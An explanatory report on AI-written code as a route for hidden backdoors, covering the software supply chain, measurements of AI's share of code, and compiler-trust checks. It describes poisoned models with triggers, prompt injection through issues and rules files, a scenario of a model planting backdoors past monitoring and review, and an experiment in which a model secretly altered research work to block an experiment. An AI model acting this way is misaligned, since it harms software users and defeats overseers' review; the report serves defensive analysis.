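# AI-Generated Code and the Spread of Hidden Backdoors in Deployed Software

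## How code reaches users and where a backdoor can enter

A backdoor is a hidden function or weakness that someone deliberately places in a program so that anyone who knows of it can get in or change what the program does. People have planted backdoors for decades, mostly in one product or package at a time. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may spread them more widely, because they write a large and growing share of new software, most of it from a few models. At Anthropic, which develops Claude, the model now writes a large majority of the code merged into production software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If one widely used model wrote the same backdoor into many programs, somebody who knew of it might get into home devices, business systems and critical infrastructure.

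That possibility is hard to assess because code passes through many people and machines before it runs. Engineers call this route the software supply chain. It consists of the tools, ready-made packages, and build machines used to make a program, and the channels that distribute and update it.

For example, suppose a company makes home routers, which connect households to the internet. Owners change their router's settings on a password-protected web page. Customers complain that the page rejects some valid passwords, and a developer asks an AI to fix the problem.

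### From the request to the merge

The router's source code, the text that programmers write and read, is stored in a repository, which also keeps every earlier version and is shared among developers. The developer describes the fault in an "issue", an entry on the repository's task list, and assigns it to a coding agent. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes whole code changes with little human input. One example is Copilot cloud agent, from the code-hosting company GitHub. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can research a repository, plan a change, fix bugs and write tests. It can also start automatically, either on a schedule or whenever somebody opens an issue.

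The agent's software combines the issue and relevant parts of the repository into a prompt for a language model. The model returns text that includes code and commands. The software runs these on a temporary machine, feeds the results back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. The agent makes its changes on a branch, a separate line of versions that leaves the main copy unchanged. GitHub lets Copilot push code to only one branch, and never directly to the main one.

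Copilot also scans the new code it writes for vulnerabilities, which are accidental or deliberate weaknesses that an attacker can use. Another scan looks for passwords and keys left in the text. A further check compares the program's dependencies, the ready-made packages it relies on, with a public list of known flaws. These scans are good at finding problems that someone has already described, but a new kind of hidden function is harder to detect.

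When the fix looks ready, it becomes a pull request, a proposed change that a developer merges into the main branch once it is accepted. Copilot used to open one for every task. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that, as of March 2026, it can work on a branch without one. The developer can then inspect the diff, a line-by-line comparison of old and new code, before deciding whether to open a pull request. Colleagues may therefore see only the end of a long exchange between one developer and the agent.

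Next, a person reviews the diff and either asks for changes or approves it. GitHub tells users to review an agent's work as they would any contributor's. It also cryptographically signs each of the agent's commits (saved sets of changes), names the person who started the task as co-author and links to the session log, so an investigator can later trace a suspicious line to the session that produced it. The signature is evidence that the agent made the commit and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the code is harmless.

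Projects differ in how strictly they review code. SLSA, an industry framework for supply-chain security, recommends that two people review every change, including changes that robots write. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* explains that somebody who controls both a robot account and a personal account could otherwise propose a change with one and approve it with the other. By the same logic, a developer who asks an agent for a fix and then approves it alone has reviewed their own work. According to SLSA, the framework does not address reviewers who approve without reading, or "bugdoors", which are malicious changes that look benign.

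### From the merge to the router

A router cannot run source code directly, so a build machine translates the code into instructions for the router's processor. The machine then packs these instructions, the dependencies and an operating system into a firmware image, a single file holding all the software on the device.

The build matters for security because an attacker can change its output without touching the source code. In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020, intruders took over a software company's build system and added malicious behaviour during each build. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* therefore separates source integrity (the code is what the producer intended and went through the expected process) from build integrity (the finished package really comes from that code). Build integrity is supported by a provenance record, a signed statement of where a piece of software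 came from and how it was built. A customer or an automatic checker can compare this record with what the producer has promised. But if a coding agent wrote a backdoor into the official repository and a reviewer approved it, the provenance record would still be accurate and the package would pass the check.

The company then signs the image with a secret key. Its routers hold a matching public key and refuse any image whose signature does not fit. This check, too, confirms where the image came from but not whether its contents are safe. OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, has a service that builds custom images on request. *Security Advisory 2024-12-06-1* (OpenWrt, 2024) describes a security researcher's finding that an outsider with no account could make the service build a malicious image and sign it with the legitimate key. Another flaw could make the service send that image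 to other people who had requested a clean one. The project deployed a fix within seven hours of the report. Marangi (2024), in *Attended Sysupgrade Server CVE-2024-54143*, reported no malicious requests in the available logs, but automatic clean-up had already deleted everything older than seven days.

The last steps are release and update. The company publishes the image on a download server, and routers fetch it automatically or their owners install it. One merged change can reach every router of that model this way. Repairs have to be distributed the same way, and they often spread slowly because people seldom update or replace routers that still work, as Krebs on Security observed of a backdoor found in 2013.

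### A flaw, a backdoor and a compromised model

That 2013 case concerned a login page much like the one in the example. The researcher Craig Heffner found that some D-Link routers skipped the password check for any request containing a particular piece of text. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, listed eight affected D-Link models and three Planex models that were probably affected in *D-Link routers authenticate administrative access using specific User-Agent string* (2013). Alpha Networks had apparently manufactured routers for both brands, and CERT/CC could not tell where in the supply chain the backdoor had entered.

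The same notice recorded another vulnerability in the web server, a stack overflow, which is a kind of memory-handling error that programmers commonly make by accident. An attacker may not care which vulnerability to use, but the two differ in how they came about, and official definitions of a backdoor differ on whether that matters. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, requires only an undocumented way of gaining access. A US government commission, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, requires an "intentionally designed vulnerability". The definition at the start of this section follows the commission in requiring intent.

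Developers can add a backdoor deliberately without meaning harm. In *Reverse Engineering a D-Link Backdoor* (2013), Heffner guessed that D-Link's developers had wanted other programs on the router to be able to change its settings, and had built a shortcut past the password. Schneier on Security's *D-Link Router Backdoor* (2013) suggested that the likely purpose was debugging. Readers can't always tell from the code whether a flaw was intentional, because a well-made bugdoor looks like an accidental mistake. Telling the two apart may take evidence from outside the program, such as messages, session logs, or the same odd mistake recurring in places where it would not occur by chance.

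A compromised model is a language model that somebody has secretly altered so that it writes code backdoors in some situations. The alteration is in the model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, and not in the router's code. A trigger, which can be a word, topic or situation, makes the model switch to its hidden behaviour. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST report on attacks against AI, note that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model's odd behaviour would make users suspicious.

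AI researchers also call this alteration a "backdoor", which causes a lot of confusion. A backdoor in the model and a backdoor in the code it writes need separate fixes. Deleting the backdoor from the router's login page doesn't prevent the model from writing it again for the next customer, and withdrawing the model doesn't fix routers that already run its code. An unaltered model can also write vulnerable code by accident.

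### Four ways in

**A compromised model** can insert a backdoor even when the developer is honest, the request is ordinary and the repository is clean. It does so when something about the job matches the trigger. An attacker could compromise a model through data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in its training data. They might target the original training or later fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Somebody with access to the model's parameters could also alter them directly. This is simplest with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, although the attacker must then persuade others to use the altered copy. The hidden behaviour may also be broader than a habit of planting one flaw. For example, a model could have a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to serve the interests of a particular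 person, company or state. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it expected narrow hidden behaviours produced by deliberate poisoning to be especially hard to catch, as NDTV reported.

**Planted instructions.** Even a sound model can write a backdoor if it follows an attacker's instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. A coding agent may encounter such instructions in issues, comments, documentation, the code of dependencies, or replies from outside tools. Gumbley and Ryan, in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, single out the connections through which agents use other tools, and rules files, which give an agent standing instructions for a project. They also warn of approval fatigue, in which developers who face a stream of machine-written changes start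 to accept them unread. GitHub's agent responds only to people with permission to change the repository, and it strips out invisible characters. Neither measure removes a harmful instruction written in plain, visible words in a document that the agent reads during its task. A comment on one issue affects one project, whereas a rules file that thousands of developers copy could affect them all.

**A hijacked tool or dependency.** The model may do nothing wrong here. The attacker takes over something that developers already trust and uses it to change code or steal passwords. For about 11 hours on October 29, 2026, a marketplace for the code editor Cursor offered malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, potentially affecting up to 5,000 users, according to Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. The malicious code tried to install a backdoor on the developers' own computers. The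 attacker would need further steps to reach the products those developers make, but a developer's computer often holds the source code, passwords and a connection to the build system. An attacker who tampers with the build can add a backdoor that doesn't appear in the diff that reviewers read, unlike one that a model writes into the source code.

An AI agent might plant a backdoor to serve its own goals, without any outside attacker. In its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered a scenario in which the model places backdoors in Anthropic's own systems that are easy for later AI models to find but hard for people to notice. Anthropic judged this unlikely to cause major harm. The model showed no sign of the consistent goals that would lead it to make many attempts. To succeed, it would need strategic planning or many attempts, as well as enough subtlety to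 get past automatic monitoring and pull request review. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it rated each of these protections as only moderately strong.

There is some experimental evidence that agents can change code without their users' knowledge. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models through a simulated research project 20 times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 runs, another model did so once, and the other ten never did. The researchers had searched for a scenario that would provoke such behaviour. The changes were meant to block an experiment the model objected to, and none of them put a backdoor in a shipped product.

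### The quantities that matter

Each way in gives an attacker, or an agent, a chance to place a backdoor in one program. Whether the result is a local nuisance or a widespread danger depends on four quantities, which a simple product ties together:

usable backdoors = N × r × s × u

Here N is the number of deployed programs that contain code from the model or tool, and r is the share of those programs in which it would write the same flaw. Of the flawed programs, s is the share in which the flaw remains after review, testing, the build and any later checks. Of the programs where the flaw remains, u is the share in which an attacker could find it, reach it and gain something by using it.

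As a hypothetical example, if a flaw recurs in 1% of 100,000 programs, checks miss it one time in ten, and an attacker can exploit one in ten of the flaws that remain, then 10 programs are exploitable. If the checks missed every case, 100 would be. The number of programs can also be misleading, since one might be an office tool with a dozen users and another the firmware of a million routers.

The product leaves out a connection between r and s. Repeating a backdoor across many programs makes it more valuable to an attacker but also easier to discover. If a flaw recurs in a thousand programs, defenders have a thousand chances to notice it, and once somebody recognises it in one, others can search for it in the rest. How far this protects anyone depends on how alike the copies are and whether anybody compares programs from different companies.

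As for u, every router of the affected models contained the D-Link backdoor, but D-Link confirmed that the settings page could not be reached from the wider internet unless somebody turned on remote access. For most owners, an attacker would therefore have needed to get onto the home network first. CERT/CC found some evidence that at least one internet provider had supplied routers with remote access enabled, which would have exposed its customers to anyone who knew the text.

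## Measurements of how much deployed software AI writes

Nobody appears to have counted N, the number of deployed programs that contain code from a particular model. Researchers and companies have instead estimated how much new code AI writes, and their estimates for 2026 range from under 1% to more than 80%. Some train software to recognise AI's style, some look for marks that coding agents leave, and others count lines inside one company or survey developers. Most of them measure code only up to the point when a developer saves or merges a change, well before anyone installs the result.

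### Recognising AI-written code by its style

In *Who is using AI to code?*, published in Science, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated AI's share of new code in Python, a popular programming language. They trained a program called a classifier to judge whether a person or an AI had written each function (a self-contained unit of code). The main advantage of a classifier over counting marks is that it can detect AI use that developers never disclosed.

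*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft of the study, describes how the team assembled the examples of human and AI code used to train the classifier. They collected functions that people had written, mostly in 2018, before capable code-writing models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from that description. Because the two versions did the same job, the classifier had to learn differences in style. On functions it had not seen, it scored a random AI-written function above a random human-written one about 96% of the time.

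The team then applied the classifier to more than 30 million commits that 160,097 developers in six countries made between 2019 and 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States, 24% in Germany and 23% in France. The earlier draft put India at 21.6%, Russia at 15.4% and China at 11.7%. The published abstract says that AI "currently" writes 29% of US functions, but the data stop in 2024. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026) also dates the figure to the last quarter of 2024, when the US share reached nearly 30%, up from around 5% in 2022. The 29% figure therefore describes the period just before coding agents became common.

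The team tested the classifier on functions that a model had written alone, but developers often edit a model's code. Newer models may also write in styles that were not in the classifier's training data. The sample covers only public Python projects, while much of the software in routers and industrial equipment is written in C.

The team also estimated that AI use at the US level raised commits per developer by just 3.6%. Most of the functions AI wrote in 2024 therefore probably replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

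### Counting the marks that agents leave

Using a coding agent often leaves traces in a project. The agent may add its name to a commit as co-author or give its branch a typical name, and developers often keep a file of instructions for it in the repository. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for these traces. About 12% of the projects contained an agent's files. After adding the evidence from commits, the researchers estimated that 22.20% to 28.66% of projects had adopted an agent by February 21, 2026, and 31.63% to 38.23% by the end of May.

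These are shares of projects, so a project that uses an agent occasionally can count as much as one that an agent wrote from scratch. A share of projects is still better than a share of lines for estimating N, because a backdoor may take up only a few lines. Younger projects were more likely to use agents, but large and mature projects used them about as often as small ones. The true share could be higher, because developers can switch the traces off and tools that only autocomplete lines leave none.

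Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), an index of public activity on GitHub, counts pull requests instead. In its December edition, 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests carried an agent's mark. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 16.9% of the sample, and all other agents together for less than 1%. The sample was small and came from two points in time, the later on a Sunday. However, Claude Code's share was similar, at 17.5%, in a full day's count at the end of November.

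Several other numbers in the index don't fit together:

- For October 2026 it puts the agents' share of public pull requests at 30.1%, across 32 programming languages. The two figures may cover different sets of projects, but Amplifying doesn't explain the gap.
- It describes Claude Code's growth from 18,800 marked pull requests a week in December 2025 to 1.9 million in late November 2026 as a 20-fold rise in six months. The numbers show a rise of about 100-fold in nearly a year.
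- It praises the growth of Jules, Google's agent, whose weekly count had dropped from 13,700 to 9. It also says that Copilot's count had halved, when it had fallen from 45,000 to 170.

The most likely explanation is that the site updates its numbers automatically and keeps older commentary around them. Copilot and Jules both lost nearly all their marked pull requests within the same four weeks, which looks more like a counting error than two products losing almost every user, though Amplifying insists that Copilot's decline is real. The 17.8% comes from a direct sample, so it is more reliable than the trends, but it is a minimum because some agents leave no mark on their work.

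The share is much lower in the open-source software that other programs depend on. RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* examined 15 widely used projects, deliberately favoring those written in C. Under 1% of roughly 24,000 commits in the first half of 2026 were marked as involving AI.

The figure is higher in a broader sample, the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most-depended-on packages in 16 package registries (the public catalogues from which developers download dependencies). Over the same six months, 4.13% of the 308,354 commits in these repositories carried a mark. Most of the difference comes from the choice of projects. Counting only the two kinds of mark that RedMonk looked for lowers the broader sample's figure to just 3.57%, and counting every kind of mark in RedMonk's 15 projects gives only 1.05%.

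In the broader sample, the monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, though nearly all of the rise came before April. Ten repositories supplied about 41% of the year's marked commits, and four in five active repositories had none.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system in Android phones and many routers and servers, requires contributors to disclose AI help. In *Re*, a message to the kernel developers' mailing list, Corbet (2026) counted 706 commits with the required tag in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Corbet said contributors widely ignored the rule, so this count is a minimum.

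Corbet recalled that developers wanted the rule so they would know which model had helped with which commit. If a model turned out to favour particular kinds of security flaw, they could then find the affected code. Someone tracing backdoors from a compromised model would need the same record, but it won't help much if most contributors leave the tag out.

### What companies report about their own code

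Companies can measure private code that outsiders never see. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged into production in May 2026. Before Claude Code's first release in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

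Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* (2026) pointed out that the figures were unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic also sells the tool it was describing, so its engineers are hardly typical.

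AI's share of lines can grow because AI adds new code or because it replaces code people would have written. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's whole output in 2024. On these numbers, Claude's share grew mainly because it added new code, unlike in the pattern Daniotti and colleagues found for 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

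At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. In *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*, Singh (2026) quotes the chief executive as saying that engineers approved the code. By October 2026, Pichai considered the percentage "meaningless" because AI deeply influenced every part of the code Google worked on, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

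That objection to the measure is fair, because when an agent drafts a function, a developer rewrites half of it and the agent then repairs the tests, no percentage can cleanly separate the agent's work from the developer's. But "influenced" is a much looser standard than "generated", and code being influenced by AI doesn't mean that AI now writes all of Google's code.

Microsoft's figure dates from 2025, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI wrote up to 30% of the company's code. Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI* still cited that number in 2026. Google's share rose quickly over the same period, so the number is probably a poor guide to Microsoft's share today.

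### What developers say in surveys

DX, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, asks developers every quarter how much of their merged code AI wrote without major human rewriting. *AI assisted engineering Q4 impact report 2025* (2025) gave an average of 22% for 266 companies. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) gave 27.4% for early 2026, from more than 500 organisations. *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) gave 52.7% for the following quarter. That report also gives different values for the two earlier quarters, 24% and 34%, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

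Some of the reported rise in AI-authored code may reflect changes in how developers answer. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) warns that developers may overstate their use of AI if they think it affects how employers judge them. They may also overlook code that agents wrote without supervision. DX therefore interprets the answers as the share of coding work that developers hand to AI, not the literal share of code. DX's customers already invest in measuring their developers, so they may also have adopted AI faster than other companies.

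The companies' own records provide some support for a real change. The median pull request in the same group grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. AI tends to write longer code, so this growth is consistent with AI producing more of it.

Survey estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That is nearly twice DX's figure for the end of that year. The two surveys reached different people, and Sonar's question also covered code that developers had written with AI's help, which DX's definition excludes.

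RunSafe Security (2025) surveyed more than 200 professionals in the US, the UK and Germany who worked on embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) for critical infrastructure. Of these, 80.5% used AI tools in development and 83.5% had deployed AI-generated code in production, according to Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality*.

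Oddly, more respondents reported deploying AI-written code than using AI tools. Some may have answered the deployment question for their whole organisation, or counted code from a supplier. Others may have tried a tool, shipped the result and described themselves as still evaluating it. The gap is only about six people in a sample of about 200, so it could also come from careless answers. RunSafe sells protection for embedded software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the risk is widespread. The survey is decent evidence that AI-written code has reached this sector, but the 83.5% is a share of respondents, not of code.

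### Why the figures range from under 1% to over 80%

| Unit counted | Population | Period | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | US developers on GitHub | End of 2024 | 29% |
| Marked commits | 15 widely used open-source projects | First half of 2026 | Under 1% |
| Marked commits | Most-depended-on open-source packages | First half of 2026 | 4.13% |
| Marked commits | First test version of Linux 7.2 | Mid-2026 | About 5% |
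| Projects with traces of an agent | 128,018 GitHub projects | End of May 2026 | 31.63–38.23% |
| Marked pull requests | Public GitHub projects | Late November 2026 | 17.8% |
| Developers' own estimates | More than 500 organisations | Second quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |
| New code | Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| Merged lines | Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% |

The choice of unit explains more of the spread in these figures than growth over time, which explains little because most of the figures come from the first half of 2026. Suppose a project receives 100 commits. An agent writes 10 of them, each with 500 lines, and people write the other 90, each with 50 lines. AI has then written 10% of the commits but 53% of the lines. If the agent marked only half of its commits, a count of marked commits would give 5%. A count of projects that use agents would include the whole project. Robbes and colleagues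 found that commits made with agents were larger than those people made alone, though the difference in real projects may be smaller than in this example.

How often developers disclose AI use can affect a measurement as much as the choice of unit. The share of commits marked as AI-assisted equals the true share multiplied by the fraction of AI-assisted commits that are marked, and nobody knows that fraction. If one in five AI-assisted kernel commits were marked, AI would have helped with about 25% of the commits in Linux 7.2, and if half were marked, about 10%.

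The populations also differ in their attitude to AI. Anthropic's engineers build coding agents and use them all day, while RedMonk had heard that the maintainers of major open-source projects, who decide what gets merged, were keeping AI-written submissions out. A low share of AI-written code in those projects and a very high one at Anthropic could both be accurate.

At companies that have embraced AI coding tools, AI probably wrote around half or more of new code by mid-2026. In the open-source packages that software is built on, AI helped with at least 4 or 5% of commits, and possibly several times that. Neither figure represents software as a whole.

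### From written code to installed software

New code is only part of any program. If a company maintains a million lines and replaces 100,000 of them each year, and AI writes half of the new lines, AI will have written 5% of the program after the first year. Much of the software in use today is older than coding agents. That limits AI's share of all deployed code much more than it limits N, because a single AI-written change adds an old program to the count.

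The amount of new code has grown. Developers uploaded changes to GitHub 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, up from 213 million a year earlier, according to Microsoft data reported in ETN's *Microsoftin data*. Pull requests involving agents rose from 83,000 to 2.3 million in ten months. Anthropic noted that GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026.

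Among recent public pull requests with a final decision, Amplifying found that developers had merged 91.1% of Claude Code's, 84.7% of those from OpenAI's agent Codex and 67.6% of Copilot's. In a small sample of merged changes from more established projects, someone other than the author had reviewed fewer than half. A merge doesn't show that the code reached a user, because many public repositories hold personal experiments that no one else will run.

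The growth slows between merging and release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match, so much of the additional code seems to produce neither new versions nor new users.

This result is a useful check on the activity counts, but it doesn't measure how much AI-written code reaches people, because one release can contain ten changes or a thousand. A router company that publishes new firmware every three months may see no increase in releases or downloads even if each version carries five times as much AI-written code. The result is better evidence about the number of programs. AI has so far expanded the pool of software that people install much less than the pool of code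 on GitHub, so an attacker would find most of the valuable targets among existing products.

Google's experience suggests that a large company can add more code to its systems without more visible failures. In an interview reported by Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, Pichai said that in the four weeks after Google introduced its Gemini 4 Argon model, engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to reverse a third fewer. Four weeks is a short period, and Mint cautioned that other causes could have contributed. Reversals are also a poor measure of backdoors, because engineers reverse a change when they notice a problem with it.

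### Devices, businesses and infrastructure

The available evidence on consumer devices covers shared components, not finished products. Many devices run the Linux kernel, so the tagged commits in Linux 7.2 may eventually reach them. But manufacturers often build on kernels that are several years old, which can delay the arrival of new code.

Two projects supplied 73% of the marked commits in RedMonk's sample. One was esp-idf, the software kit for a family of chips common in smart plugs, light bulbs and other connected household goods, which gives AI-written code a more direct route into those products. The other was OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt their connections. The numbers are small, at a few dozen commits, but a low average is not very reassuring when the marked commits are concentrated in two components that an enormous number of products share.

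Evidence for business systems is stronger, because DX's sample includes finance, retail and healthcare companies and DX asked about merged code. Business products may contain even more AI-written code when their makers work mainly through agents. Microsoft began selling its business assistant Copilot Cowork worldwide in June 2026. Spargo (2026) reported in *Satya Nadella admits Microsoft underestimated AI before changing its engineering strategy* that on October 21, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the main branch of the product's backend, the part that runs on Microsoft's servers. That is about 135 per engineer, or one every four minutes in a nine-hour shift. One unusual team on one day can't represent the industry, but it shows that a product already on sale to businesses can change faster than its engineers can read the changes.

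Public measurements work worst for private systems. Copilot has 4.7 million paying users, and companies use it largely in repositories that Amplifying and academic researchers cannot search.

Nobody has published an AI-written share of code for critical infrastructure comparable to those for Google or Anthropic. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reported that RunSafe's respondents had AI-written code in equipment for power grids, medicine, vehicles and industrial plants, and nearly half had it in more than one system. Only 19% named code generation as their use of AI, while 28% named testing, which suggests that AI may write a modest part of the software in these machines.

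Even a small amount of AI-written code could matter in plant controllers. Help Net Security noted that many operators still install security fixes by hand, which leaves known flaws open longer. A flawed line that might be fixed the next day in a web service could remain in a plant controller much longer.

### Concentration in a few tools and models

A few products write most AI-generated code. Amplifying attributes 225.8 million public commits and pull requests to 22 coding agents. Claude Code produced 83% of them, and Claude Code, Cursor and Replit Agent together produced 94%. By comparison, if a hundred models shared this work equally, compromising one would affect about 1% of AI-written code.

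Those shares exaggerate Claude Code's lead. Claude Code signs its commits by default, whereas Codex does not sign commits and much of the work done in Cursor's editor appears under the developer's own name. Claude Code also makes about 45 commits for every pull request it opens, compared with about two for Copilot. When Amplifying counts only pull requests that agents opened, Codex comes first with 5.1 million, followed by Claude Code with 4.2 million, about a third of the total, and Copilot with 1.9 million. That one-third share is also doubtful, because the same index counts 1.9 million marked pull requests from Claude Code in a single week.

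In the packages that other software depends on most, contributors who named an AI tool in their commits over the year to July 2026 named Claude Code 57% of the time and Copilot 28%. Counts differ, but in each one two or three products account for most of the visible AI work.

How much code a compromised model could affect depends on that model's share of AI-written code, and the market shares of coding tools are only a rough guide to this. Copilot and Cursor let developers choose between models from several companies, so Anthropic's models can write code through a competitor's product, which would make their share larger than Claude Code's alone. Tools also switch to new models over time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026 and has released others since. If somebody had compromised just one of these models, it could have planted backdoors only in code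 written while developers were using it, unless its successors had acquired the same behavior.

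## The reasoning on how far one backdoor could spread

A backdoor can reach many programs in two ways. An attacker can plant it in one component that many customers install, such as a shared package or a widely sold product, as in the SolarWinds and XZ attacks. Or a compromised model can write a similar flaw into many programs one at a time, even if they share no supplier, component or developer.

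The difference matters most once somebody finds the backdoor. A company that hears about a tainted package can check whether its products contain that version and install a clean one. Flaws that a model wrote separately share no name or version number, and the code around them differs, so each owner has to find and repair their own. But the attacker has less control over these flaws, because a compromised model inserts them only when developers request code that matches its trigger, while a tainted component reaches its users with the next update.

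The two patterns can combine. If a compromised model writes its flaw into a popular package, the flaw reaches everyone who depends on that package, including companies that never use AI.

The XcodeGhost attack of 2015 falls between the two. Attackers offered a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing iPhone apps, and developers used it because it downloaded faster in China than the official version. It added hidden code to the apps they built. Researchers estimated at the time that about 4,000 apps were affected. According to internal Apple emails quoted in Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack*, 128 million customers had downloaded more than 2,500 affected apps. Like a compromised model, the tampered Xcode was a tool that produces code, but it added the same code to every app.

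### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's check

The classic attack of this kind uses a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described altering a C compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a second password that Thompson knew.

Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second alteration. C compilers are written in C, and each version compiles the next. The second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the new compiler. Thompson could then compile the altered source once, install the result and delete the alterations from the source. The source code of both the login program and the compiler was then clean, but every new compiler still contained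 the backdoor. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who use untrusted code.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a reply from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built with itself, the check has three steps:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, trusted compiler. The two compilers translate differently, so the result will not look like the suspect, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
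2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler. Both files now come from the same source code, translated by programs that should behave identically, so they should match bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's alterations, the files will differ. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to subvert the second compiler as well, and defenders can choose that compiler after the attack. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one deliberately corrupted compiler.

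A match shows only that the source code and the finished compiler correspond, so somebody still has to read the source code. A match also gives more confidence when the second compiler is more different from the first. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler, got identical results on three operating systems with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomed this result on his web page about the method, *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, but noted that it added only limited confidence because the systems were so similar.

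### Why the check does not carry over to language models

*Beyond Trusting Trust* (McDanel, 2025) compares language models to Thompson's compiler and argues that the models are harder to inspect. Analysts can follow a compiler's logic instruction by instruction, but a model's behaviour comes from a vast number of parameters acting together. Unlike Thompson's compiler, however, a compromised model writes its backdoor into source code, where a reviewer could see it.

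Wheeler's comparison works only when there is a single correct output. Source code determines what a compiler must do, and the method requires a compiler that gives the same output every time. A request to fix a login page has many acceptable answers, and a model may give a different one each time. Two models that nobody has tampered with will therefore usually write different code, so a difference between their outputs is not evidence of tampering.

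Rebuilding the model doesn't solve the problem either. Repeating its training would be enormously expensive and unlikely to produce the same parameters bit for bit. If an attacker had poisoned the training data, even a perfect rebuild would reproduce the backdoor.

McDanel proposes a looser comparison. Several models answer the same request, and each one scores how likely it would have been to write each token (a short piece of text) in the others' code. The system then chooses the answer that the other models score as most likely on average. The paper reports no experiments. It says that for the method to work, the models must not share the same hidden weakness, and the malicious part must be large relative to the whole answer.

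The second condition is a serious limitation, because a backdoor can be tiny. Suppose a function has 500 tokens, and five of them create the backdoor. If ordinary tokens have a surprise score of 0.5 and the malicious ones score 6, the average rises only from 0.5 to 0.555. Harmless differences in style could easily change the average by as much.

The first condition is also difficult to meet. In a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, apparently because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this result to AI models that write and check code:

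chance that a flaw escapes = average chance of writing it × average chance of missing it + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two failures occur on the same tasks. For example, suppose one model writes a flaw in 10% of tasks and a second model would miss such a flaw in 20% of them. If the failures were unrelated, 2% of tasks would end with an undetected flaw. If the second model missed every flaw the first one wrote, the figure would be 10%. Ghanem argues that models trained on the same public code tend towards the second case, even when they come from different companies, but treats it as a hypothesis that AI builders, defenders and testers fail together. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) offers a little support, finding that three models given identical requests mostly produced the same kinds of flaw.

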